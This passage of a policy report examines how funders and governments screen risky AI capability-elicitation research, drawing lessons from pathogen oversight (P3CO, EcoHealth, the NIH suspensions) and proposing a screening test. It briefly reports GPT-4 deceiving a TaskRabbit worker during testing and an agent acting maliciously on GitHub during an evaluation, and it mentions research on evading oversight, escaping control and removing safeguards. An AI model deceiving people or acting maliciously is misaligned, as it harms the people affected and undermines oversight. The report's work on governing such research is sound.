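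A risk review would fit naturally into the grant investigation. Open Philanthropy warned that some replies might take longer because staff needed to consult outside advisers, so it could get specialist help. But the call did not tell applicants to expect questions about risk, and a team could have designed an entire project before anybody asked where it would store the data. Asking earlier was justified because the sums were large. Open Philanthropy had already awarded $25 million through its previous benchmark call by the time that call closed in July 2024.

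### The AI Safety Fund's written requirement

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Forum, which is the developers' own industry body, has managed the fund directly since then.

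In November 2024 the AI Safety Fund asked for proposals in biosecurity and cybersecurity, mostly for elicitation research, and offered up to $600,000 for projects of a year or less. Its biosecurity *RFP* (2024) invited benchmarks and uplift studies of whether models help people to conceal a weapons project, use specialised biological design tools or get round controls on pathogens. Its cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) invited similar studies of finding and exploiting new software vulnerabilities and of automating complex attacks.

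Both documents have almost the same criterion, headed "Ethics". Applicants must:

- set out specific safety protocols for the immediate risks of the research and for the possible later effects of its findings;
- explain how they will handle and secure sensitive data and results throughout the project, and who will have access;
- have a clear protocol for identifying and managing security-sensitive findings, particularly unexpected ones;
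- avoid methods that might mislead or compromise collaborators without their informed consent.

In the biosecurity version, the fund's examples of such collaborators are contract research organisations and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers. The precaution is sensible because one way to test whether a model can evade oversight is to have it place an order with a real company. But the rule protects only collaborators, so it might not have covered the TaskRabbit worker who received deceptive messages during the testing of GPT-4.

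The fund's requirements cover some of the same ground as the eight P3CO criteria:

| What HHS required under P3CO | Nearest requirement in the AI Safety Fund's calls |
|---|---|
| Independent experts judge the research sound | The fund's evaluators assess feasibility, relevance and the team's qualifications |
| The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic | The work applies directly to frontier models |
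| The benefits justify the risks | The fund assesses benefits, but has no explicit test of whether they justify the risks |
| No safer method would work equally well | None |
| The team and institution can work safely and respond to accidents | The team has safety protocols and secure data handling |
| The team will communicate results responsibly | The team has a protocol for sensitive findings and can justify limiting access |
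| The type of funding allows oversight | The applicant can sign the fund's grant agreement |
| The research is ethically justifiable | The team does not mislead collaborators |

The missing fourth criterion matters most, because an applicant with excellent security could meet the fund's written requirements while proposing a hazardous test that a proxy task could replace. The fund also does not state, as HHS did, that failing a single criterion rules out a proposal, though its use of "must" suggests that an applicant with no safety protocol would struggle to get funding.

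Some of the other criteria instead favor openness. The fund prefers open-source release, and a team that wants to limit access has to justify it. For a test set about weapons, it would make more sense to ask the team to justify publishing. Applicants also need a plan for getting feedback from the wider research community, which would be difficult if the part of the project that most needs checking is also the sensitive part. The fund may pass strong applications to other philanthropists if the applicant agrees. This helps good projects find money, but more people then read the hazardous ones.

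Applicants had to confirm beforehand that they could sign the fund's grant agreement. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a funding call that followed a month later, had the same condition. Showing people the contract before they apply is good practice because it lets a university's lawyers object to a security condition before the researchers have planned around the money.

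The fund has paid for both hazardous and protective research. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, describes the fund's support for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to help find out whether models could enable malicious people to do dangerous virology. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who together received more than $5 million. They included Apollo Research, for tools to monitor AI agents for scheming, and the California Institute of Technology, for a system to detect dangerous proteins. The best evidence on whether the ethics criterion works would be the number of proposals it stopped or changed.

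### British bounties and grants

The UK's AI Security Institute buys tests as well as giving grants. In late 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it offered bounties for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet, and for scaffolding that would bring out more of a model's abilities. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the technical staff reviewed. If a test design was good enough, the applicant received £2,000 for computing costs and went on to build the test. The Institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for each successful test.

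Reviewing a design before anyone builds it suits hazardous work, because the applicant can then meet a request for a safer version in a few hours rather than months. The AI Safety Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* required contributors to build their tests in Inspect, the Institute's open-source testing software. This common format lets the Institute run the tests itself, on models that the contributor never handles.

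The Institute hired another organisation to administer its fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, lists the contract at £2.3 million, from October 2024 to March 2025. The same notice mentions research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals. Hiring an administrator is ordinary, but each organisation can assume that the other is looking out for hazards, so the contract should name the one responsible.

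The AI Security Institute opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research in fields such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse, according to the Institute's *Grants*. Proposals have to describe research that would not happen without this money. Governments often apply that test to avoid paying for work that someone else would have funded, but it also bears on risk. If a project would not happen without the grant, the funder can prevent its hazards by refusing it and is partly responsible for them if it approves.

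The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) makes eligibility subject to due diligence, which for grants usually has a purpose other than safety. For the Alignment Project, which the Institute also leads, the Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists checks on legal registration, financial viability and fraud risk, and allows for further checks. None of the listed checks covers whether an applicant can keep a dangerous model safely.

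The Alignment Project mainly funds ways to keep AI systems under control. It is not an elicitation programme, but it accepts projects that investigate new threats. A coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies launched it with £15 million in July 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, when it announced 60 projects. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, also from the Institute, lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's ability to deliver. It mentions risk under feasibility, where applicants should consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies". Because the phrase appears there, it probably refers mostly to things that could stop the project from succeeding.

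The selection procedure suits hazardous work better than the criteria do. The Institute gives each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor, an expert who spends about three weeks helping improve the proposal and can advise on its risks. The sponsor has no vote on the proposal, because people who have helped shape a project tend to become its advocates. A separate panel assesses the proposal, and each member of the coalition may also apply its own criteria. A funder could review risk the same way, by having one specialist help the team make its design safer and others judge whether it is safe enough.

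The AI Security Institute handles several other matters case by case. If a project needs ethics approval, the funders will advise on whether they can release money conditionally before it is granted. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the type of project. Applicants can also ask for dedicated computing hardware on security or safety grounds, which could help a small team more than requiring it to improve its own security. Case-by-case decisions are reasonable for a programme with such varied projects, but applicants can't plan for them, and outsiders can't tell whether the funders treated similar projects alike.

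### What the contract lets a funder do

DSIT, the British government department that funds the Institute, has published the standard agreement for its own Alignment Project grants. Recipients may not change the funded activities on their own, but DSIT can change them by giving written notice. It reviews each grant monthly and can demand improvements. If a recipient breaks the terms, DSIT can suspend or reduce payments, end the grant and ask for its money back. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice.

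Recipients have to tell DSIT immediately about any event that threatens to interfere with the project or could damage its reputation. That would certainly include a serious accident, but it might not include a near miss that nobody outside the team noticed, even though near misses are the incidents other laboratories could learn from with the least harm. Recipients must also obey export control laws, which may matter if they send sensitive technical information abroad.

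None of the agreement's thirty clauses deals specifically with hazardous data or models, or requires a review before publication. Recipients own what they produce, but one clause gives DSIT an irrevocable licence to reproduce, publish and sublicense all of it in support of other projects. For most alignment research, this is a good way to spread the benefits of public money. But if a funder used the same wording for elicitation research, the licence would also let it publish and sublicense the dangerous test questions and the fine-tuned model. A funder that borrows a standard contract should exclude such material from the licence, or at least restrict who may receive it.

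Payment schedules also give funders control. DSIT normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. The Foresight Institute, a US-based nonprofit funder, may pay for longer or more expensive projects in instalments as the team completes each milestone, according to its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025). A risk reviewer could use those milestones to separate the harmless early work from the hazardous part, and withhold the money for that part until the team has shown that its precautions work.

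The Institute may have stricter internal rules for its own tests. In a description of its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said that it keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and restricts the publication of sensitive results. The AI Security Institute reported that an agent acted maliciously on the software platform GitHub during an evaluation. In October 2026, after this incident, it gave an update on recent security changes to its dangerous capability tests.

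### What the laboratories' frameworks decide

The main decisions in a developer's frontier safety framework come after the capability test. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a new model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. Triggers included a fourfold increase in effective training compute and six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the company had shown that the model was below the relevant threshold.

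OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covered every frontier model the company planned to release and any update that brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, could recommend deeper investigation, and advised the company's leadership, who made the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, set "critical capability levels" and used regular tests to warn when a model was approaching one. Before releasing a model that had reached such a level, the company would review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use in a given setting.

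The people named in these documents decide what happens to the model. The earlier decision, whether to run a particular test, might be made by a research lead, a security team or the same senior group. Who decides hardly matters for a harmless question set, but it matters a great deal when the test involves training a model to be as dangerous as possible. An outside partner should ask who approved the test, under what written rule, and whether that person was free to refuse.

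A risk reviewer inside a laboratory may find it difficult to refuse a test, since the company has promised to test. If a jump in computing power triggers an assessment, a reviewer who blocks the assessment makes the company break its commitment. The reviewer will therefore mostly decide which machines to use, how many staff to involve, and how much training in the dangerous subject to include. A foundation has more freedom because it has made no promise to fund any particular test.

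### Evaluators under the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds to the pressure to test. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models using state-of-the-art elicitation, strong enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve, and to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

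How much these evaluators learn depends on what the developer lets them do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. The code calls for "appropriate" access but, as the paper points out, does not specify what this means in practice.

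An evaluator's level of access to a model affects safety as well as rigour. An evaluator who uses the same interface as a paying customer adds little risk. One who can use a version without refusals, fine-tune the model or hold a copy of its weights can measure far more, but a thief could also steal far more from them. Open Philanthropy's research questions in 2025 included what each level of access adds to an evaluation and what security risks it brings. A funder should therefore find out what access the developer has agreed to before deciding how much security to require, since a budget that is adequate for prompting a model through a website will not cover storing its weights securely.

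Open Philanthropy also sought research on verifiable auditing, in which a developer would run an outsider's test on its own machines and prove it had done so honestly. The evaluator would not need direct access to the model, and in some versions the developer would not see the test. This would remove much of the conflict between security and independence, but Open Philanthropy thought verifiable auditing would require significant breakthroughs.

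### Stanford's condition for releasing grant money

Stanford University has shown that a funder can require AI researchers to complete a risk review before they receive their grants. Its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which funds the university's own researchers, introduced the Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Like other American universities, Stanford already had an institutional review board, but these boards consider harm to research participants. Much AI research has no participants or poses its main risks to other people.

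The review worked as follows:

1. Researchers submitted a short statement with their grant application. It described the main risks that the project posed to society, the principles they would follow to reduce those risks, and how they had applied the principles to the design.
2. The institute reviewed the applications for merit and chose the ones it wanted to fund.
3. A panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology read the statements for those proposals and gave the researchers feedback.
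4. If the panel still had concerns, it went back and forth with the researchers until they had agreed on changes or precautions.
5. The institute released the money once the process was complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised issues about harm to minority groups, whether the research plan included a diverse range of affected people, dual use, and whether the data represented the population fairly. In surveys and interviews afterwards, 58 per cent of the researchers felt the review had influenced the design of their project. All of the researchers were willing to go through it again, and they asked for more help in thinking through the issues.

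These results are encouraging about cost and cooperation. Researchers did not widely resist the process, and more than half thought it had changed something. The results are weaker evidence about safety, because they come from the researchers' own accounts, there was no comparison group, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new experiment to a reworded paragraph. Nobody measured whether the changes prevented harm, which would have been very hard with 41 projects in a year.

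Stanford was also reviewing ordinary AI research, where the panel's job was to improve projects rather than reject them. A broad faculty panel is well placed to notice that a medical dataset leaves out certain patients, but it would need outside help to judge whether a laboratory could protect a model trained on weapons data. Other parts of the procedure would suit elicitation research well. Every applicant wrote about risk at the start, while the design was still easy to change, but the panel read only the statements from proposals with a real chance of funding. The panel could also review projects that no official had suspected of being risky, which P3CO did not allow.

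### Who can refuse

Stanford's panel had influence because the researchers needed the money. A developer that pays for its own tests does not need a funder's consent. It has the model, the computers and the staff, and can pay for outside expertise. In July 2024, for example, Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose evaluations of dangerous capabilities for it to fund. Anthropic also contributes to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. The AI Safety Fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not count against a proposal. This protects applicants' opinions but gives the fund no say over what the companies do in their own laboratories.

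If a foundation rejects a proposal, a company may do the work internally instead. That could be an improvement if the company has better security and already has a guarded copy of the model. It could also mean that outsiders never see the results, or that the company designs the test around the question it prefers. Before refusing, a funder should find out whether the developer is likely to do the same research anyway, and on what terms.

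An outside team that wants to study an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and often its engineers' time, so the developer can refuse the project even if a funder approves it. A team working on a model with published weights doesn't need that permission. If the team belongs to a university or a small nonprofit and has no other source of money, the funder may be the only organisation outside the team's own institution that has to agree.

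## Deciding which proposals need a risk review

A funder needs a trigger, a rule that staff can apply quickly to decide which proposals get a full risk review. If it sends every proposal to a risk panel, it will use up the panel's time on harmless work. Sending only the proposals that sound alarming will miss dangerous ones with dull titles. Biosecurity policies have relied on lists of agents or topics, lists of outcomes, and judgements of likely consequences, usually in some combination.

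### How each kind of trigger goes wrong

A list of biological agents is the easiest test to apply, but it misses dangerous organisms that nobody thought to list and includes harmless work on listed ones. An AI funder's equivalent would be a list of topics, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. That list would cover a quiz based on a virology textbook but might miss a new way to remove any model's refusals.

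A list of outcomes avoids this problem because it applies to any organism, but somebody has to predict the outcome before the experiment. Johns Hopkins immunologist Gigi Gronvall objects that researchers can't always do this, and that they do the experiment because they are uncertain, according to the 虎嗅网 translation of a report in *Science*. Lists of outcomes also tend to leave out scale. The 2026 list includes drug resistance whether the organism spreads quickly or slowly, so a second test has to separate the serious cases from the rest.

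Judging a proposal's likely consequences takes scale into account directly, but people can judge the same proposal differently. Under the P3CO framework, an agency had to refer work to HHS if it was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes GAO's finding that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". As a result, HHS could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should. In January 2023, GAO recommended that HHS write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated".

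Under the verbal standard in the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The definition excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is more guidance than HHS gave in 2017, but it still leaves room for disagreement. People would ordinarily call a one-in-a-thousand chance highly unlikely, but few would call it trivial if the outcome were a pandemic.

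### The EcoHealth grant

In May 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies how diseases pass from wildlife to people. The grant funded research on the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one experiment there, according to the Congressional Research Service, researchers combined parts of different coronaviruses and found that the result could infect human cells.

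The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth, describes in detail how officials handled the risk. In May 2016, staff at NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, read a progress report and told EcoHealth that the work might fall under the funding pause then in force. EcoHealth replied eleven days later that the planned viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also offered to stop experiments with any virus that grew much better than expected, inform NIAID and help decide what to do next.

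NIAID accepted the explanation in July 2016 and wrote the safeguard into the award. It reassessed the grant in 2018, after P3CO had replaced the pause, and again concluded that the department did not need to review it. For the grant's fifth year, NIAID required EcoHealth to notify it immediately if a virus grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain. Under this condition, further work might still need department-level review if NIAID's prediction proved wrong.

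The delayed trigger failed. EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system that July but did not submit the report until 3 August 2021. Department policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of the deadline, but the auditors found no evidence that it did so until July 2021. After reading the report, NIH concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately.

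EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and that the virus showed enhanced growth. It also says it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report. NIH could not tell from the two reports whether the experiments were the same. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report does not count as immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify NIH. NIH told the auditors it did not believe either experiment was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19.

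Whether NIH should have referred the grant is less clear. The auditors did not assess the science and took no position. According to the Congressional Research Service, some argue that both the pause and P3CO should have covered the study. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. P3CO had no written standard for settling this.

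The weaknesses in the procedure are clearer. NIAID's instructions told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a proposal to its internal review committee. On 30 April 2020, staff considering another EcoHealth award noticed a possible enhanced pathogen. They asked EcoHealth about it and decided by 7 May, without consulting the committee, that no further action was needed. They added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and report if it got certain results. For the third award, NIAID said the application had contained enough information to rule out a referral, but it gave the auditors no other record that it had considered one. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction to err on the side of inclusion.

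In both 2016 and 2020, NIAID relied heavily on facts supplied by the organisation seeking funding. An AI funder will often be in the same position, since only the applicants know exactly what they plan to train. The funder can at least have someone with no stake in the grant read their answers. If it relies on a promise to report surprises, it should specify which results must be reported, by when and to whom. The 2026 policy does part of this by giving scientists 24 hours to report work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research.

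### The forty suspended projects

In 2025, NIH drew complaints that it had included too much. After President Trump's order in May, NIH's leadership asked NIAID to identify projects that could be dangerous gain-of-function research. NIAID staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called this assessment inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

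NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged 12 of those under the clause on making an organism resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to the group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system, while others were trying to weaken the bacterium. The group, citing the *Washington Post*, says that Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

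Treatment Action Group advocates for this research, but the reviewers' assessment suggests that its complaint has some basis. Some choices besides tuberculosis were also puzzling. According to the article on 虎嗅网, some of the suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. In July 2025, ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, led a letter from scientific societies arguing that the suspended research was already closely scrutinized.

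NIH's reasoning has some merit, because a first screen should be broad and the EcoHealth case shows the danger of letting a programme's own staff decide which of its projects need no outside review. But a broad screen is reasonable only if a second review soon follows. NIH had no outside body ready to do one, so the projects were still on hold more than a year later. The delay matters because tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year.

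The two triggers also flagged very different numbers of projects. Under P3CO, NIH referred four projects in about seven years. In 2025, working from a list of outcomes, it suspended more than 40 awards in under three months. According to Treatment Action Group, Memoli also sent the White House a list of 172 more for possible suspension. Most of the difference probably came from the wording of the rule and how broadly officials read it, rather than from an increase in dangerous work.

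### The dispute over the 2026 definitions

The 2026 policy kept the resistance clause that had led NIH to suspend many tuberculosis projects. ASM (2026) calls the definitions broad and says the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous. Because the penalties are severe, it expects a ban on large areas of useful work. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the United States should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the research safely. Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) reports that even some supporters of tighter control fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

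The government defends the policy partly on the grounds that it makes review more independent. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work. Nextgov lists his three principles for the policy: some research is too risky to pursue; the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks; and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for how they do so. HHS says it will continue to support research that leads to vaccines, treatments and diagnostics.

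Some outside specialists accept the need for a stricter approach. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order when it came out, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A writer for the newsletter biosafetynow goes further and rejects the complaint that the order's definitions were vague, arguing that the 2024 policy was very detailed but never properly dealt with dangerous gain-of-function research. Detailed rules can give false reassurance. The Congressional Research Service warns that a narrow definition may have little effect, and that people may interpret any definition in a way that lets their research continue outside the policy.

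The definitions are also narrower than the list of seven outcomes suggests, because a project must be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society as well, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If officials take this second condition seriously, it should exclude many of the tuberculosis studies, because the disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it.

Both sides have a point, because the government uses the same seven outcomes for two purposes. A broad list is tolerable as a trigger for review, since a mistake delays a project by a few months. It is much harder to defend as a ban, because a mistake can end a useful project or leave a laboratory without funding for years. An AI funder can therefore use a fairly vague trigger, provided that it leads only to a prompt second look.

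### How each policy treats work done on computers

Elicitation research would seldom meet any of these triggers. Under the DURC policies and P3CO, a project had to involve an actual pathogen or toxin, and testing a language model does not. The U.S. Government addressed in silico models and computational approaches in its 2024 policy, but only in voluntary guidance on other research that might pose biosafety or biosecurity risks.

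The 2026 policy prohibits purely computational research only if it involves a country, institution or person of concern. This test depends on who takes part, regardless of what the model can do. The policy would therefore bar federal funding for harmless biological modelling in a country of concern, but would not stop an American team from training a model to be as good as possible at designing dangerous agents.

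Universities may find the clause hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes it much as the policy does. But the University of Nebraska–Lincoln told its scientists in *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) that the policy applies to all life sciences research, including in silico work. This reading has some basis, because institutions must check all their life sciences research and the policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. Yet both gain-of-function definitions require research "with a biological agent", so a scientist who checked a purely computational project would find that neither applied.

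A study of whether a chatbot can answer virology questions may not count as life sciences research, because the team is studying the chatbot. But participants in an uplift trial in a real laboratory handle organisms, so a university with federal life science funding would have to check the trial, although it should easily clear one that uses harmless organisms.

Participants at a National Academies workshop discussed how restrictions on sharing computational biology research could sacrifice benefits for human health. But several also thought biological models could give people capabilities equal to or greater than those existing policies were written to control.

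Private funders have promised more than the government has, but they do not yet have the tools to keep that promise. The NTI Compact says that pre-funding reviews should cover in silico proposals whose designs could be harmful if someone physically made them. But the NTI guidance does not yet include screening questions for work done entirely on computers. It also excludes proposals that use AI to design biological products that someone could then make. NTI has promised a separate framework for those proposals, but still described it as forthcoming in September 2026.

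The framework will probably have limited use in elicitation research even after it is published, because its announced subject is biological design. A funder would still need its own way to screen a study of whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory. None of these biosecurity policies was meant for models that attack computer networks or manipulate people.

### A screening test for elicitation proposals

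The following test is original to this report, and no funder has tried it. It combines a list of topics with questions about what the project will produce and whom it could affect. The applicant answers in about a page, and a staff member who is not sponsoring the grant checks the answers. An outcome counts if people who know the subject would give it more than a trivial chance of happening, and an answer of "don't know" counts as "yes".

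1. **Subject.** Does the project concern an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as making weapons, attacking computer networks, manipulating many people or escaping human control? Does it concern a general way to remove a model's safeguards, or an ability whose potential for harm nobody has assessed?
2. **Products and access.** Will the project create, hold or give people access to something that would help an attacker? Examples are a model with its safeguards off, a model trained to be better at a hazardous task, an unpublished technique, and a dataset that brings together scattered hazardous information for the first time. Will participants learn a hazardous skill that ordinary courses do not teach?
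3. **Contact.** Could the model affect people who have not agreed to take part, or computer systems outside the test?
4. **Surprises.** What result, or change of plan, would turn a no to question 2 or 3 into a yes?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the proposal goes back to the ordinary funding process. If the answer to question 1 is yes, and so is the answer to question 2 or question 3, the proposal needs a full risk review. If the subject is hazardous but the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both no, the funder can go ahead without a full review, but should write the answer to question 4 into the grant agreement, with a reporting deadline and the name of the person to tell.

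The first question is deliberately broad, and most elicitation proposals will meet its criterion. It is based on NTI's idea that an unknown risk deserves a closer look. The answers to the next two questions mostly determine which proposals need a review. These questions are about what could escape from the project, because an elicitation proposal usually aims to find a dangerous ability, so reviewers can learn little about its risk from its stated purpose.

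These are the results for three invented proposals:

| Proposal | Subject | Products and access | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university team writes 400 multiple-choice questions from virology textbooks and puts them to publicly available chatbots | Yes | No | No | No full review; reporting condition |
| A nonprofit measures whether a chatbot without refusals helps 100 novices do harmless laboratory tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Full review |
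| A company trains a model with published weights to become as good as possible at breaking into computer networks | Yes | Yes | Don't know | Full review |

The multiple-choice test covers a sensitive subject, so screening by topic alone would have sent it to the panel, even though anyone can find the answers in a library. The answer to question 4 matters here because the team may find that the chatbots answer nearly everything correctly and decide to write harder questions. If the team then asks working virologists for practical knowledge that is not in the textbooks, the answer key becomes a hazardous product. The grant agreement should require the team to report that change before anyone writes the new questions.

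It is less obvious that the uplift trial needs a review. All the laboratory tasks are harmless proxies, and the novices learn techniques that an undergraduate course would teach, so an outcome-based trigger from biology would probably not require one. But while 50 of the 100 novices will work without the chatbot for comparison, the other 50 will use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and they could ask it about anything, not just the assigned tasks. That access is why the trial needs a review. If the nonprofit used the public version of the chatbot with its safeguards on, the answer to question 2 would be no. Applicants who see the test beforehand might make that change themselves, though they would then learn less about what a determined attacker could do.

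The training project needs a full review by any sensible test, yet none of the biosecurity policies would apply to it. If it succeeds, the company will have a file containing a model that is better at attacking networks than the one it started with. The company says the model will practise only on simulated networks, but it has not yet shown that these are cut off from the internet, so the answer to the question about contact is "don't know".

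Using standard methods does not exempt a project from review. The company might object that anyone could train the same model, and it could point out that Shevlane and colleagues left fine-tuning with off-the-shelf methods out of their comparison with gain-of-function research. The reviewers should consider this objection, because a model that anyone can make adds less danger than a new one. But if a project needs skilled staff and a large computing budget, it is often untrue that anyone could do it, and someone who steals the finished model would need neither the staff nor the budget.

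The test will probably flag too many cybersecurity projects for review, because researchers studying what a model can do often need one with its safeguards off. To avoid repeating NIH's experience in 2025, the funder should have someone who knows the field look at each flagged proposal within, say, two weeks. That person should be able to return it to the ordinary process with a written reason.

Missed cases are harder to find because nobody looks at them again. Some applicants will not recognise a hazard in their own project, and others will play it down. A foundation could copy the 2026 policy's random audits at little cost. If its staff cleared 40 elicitation proposals in a year, an outside specialist could check a random ten in a day or two.

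## Choosing the reviewers and holding them to account

Once a funder has flagged a proposal, it has to find reviewers who understand the hazard, can reply in reasonable time and, ideally, have no stake in the decision. Few people meet all three criteria, because those who know how to elicit dangerous capabilities tend to work for the organisations that do it, and people without such ties usually need longer to understand a proposal.

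| Reviewer | What they know | What they stand to gain | How fast they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's own staff | The applicant, the budget and the field in general, but seldom the details of the hazard | A programme that funds exciting work makes its staff look good | Days to weeks |
| An expert panel under secrecy agreements | The hazard in detail, if the funder chooses well | Members may want jobs, grants or model access from the parties | Two to four weeks, if members have signed beforehand |
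| The grantee's institution | The team, its security and its past mistakes | The grant money | Weeks, if it already has a committee |
| A government body | Threats described in classified reports | Its parent agency may want the research to go ahead, or politicians may want it stopped | 90 days is the target in the 2026 US policy |
| A board independent of all of them | Whatever its members know and the parties disclose | Little from any one grant, though people will blame it more for an accident than for lost research | Up to 120 days in a US Senate bill |

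The times for the first three are rough estimates.

### When the funding agency decides what to refer

US agencies have long overseen the research they fund. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Texas A&M University, argues that this creates a conflict of interest, or at least the appearance of one. It points out that the government gives oversight of air travel and nuclear power to independent agencies.

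P3CO separated the two roles only partly. The review group belonged to HHS, but it saw only the proposals NIH sent. According to GAO's January 2026 report, NIAID's internal review committee decides whether a proposal needs departmental review. It also identifies applicants' options, including modifying or removing the risky work so that the department never has to see the proposal. That may well make the project safer, but it also means that nobody outside NIH can check whether the committee was right about which proposals needed departmental review.

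NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list. Most of these probably had nothing to do with enhanced pathogens, so the four referrals do not prove that NIH was holding back cases it should have referred. To judge whether it was, outsiders would need to know how many proposals the committee considered but did not refer.

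HHS's advice was also nonbinding, as The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports. On the public record, NIH followed it all four times, so the choice of what to refer was probably a bigger weakness than the lack of a veto.

Review by an institution's own committee has a similar problem. FDA officials told GAO that their agency had never denied funding or approval to pathogen research because of its risks. The FDA's committees can keep sending a project back until the researchers have dealt with every concern, so the lack of refusals could mean that the committees fix problems early. It could also mean that people dislike refusing their colleagues. Figures on how many projects the committees changed, and by how much, would help distinguish between these explanations.

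### Secret reviewers and unpublished reasons

The public learned from press reports in early 2019 that HHS had approved new experiments with enhanced pathogens. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, objected that HHS had published neither the reviewers' names nor its assessment of the risks and benefits. NIH does publish the names of the people on its ordinary scientific review committees.

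They accept that NIH can keep its reviews of ordinary grants confidential, because the main risk there is that a better project goes unfunded. But research on enhanced pathogens endangers the public, so they think the public should see the reasoning, including any dissent, before the research is funded. They would let HHS omit experimental details that might help a competitor, if the decision still made sense without them. They also want the NIH director or the health secretary to sign each approval, so that a senior official is responsible for it.

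At a 2022 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, one speaker complained that an unknown group of bureaucrats was making these decisions without any "oversight of the oversight". HHS had a reason for withholding the names. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, reports in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the committee's chair said NIH staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. But it also reports that HHS did not give the names even to GAO. GAO could have checked the members' expertise and conflicts of interest in private without exposing anyone to threats.

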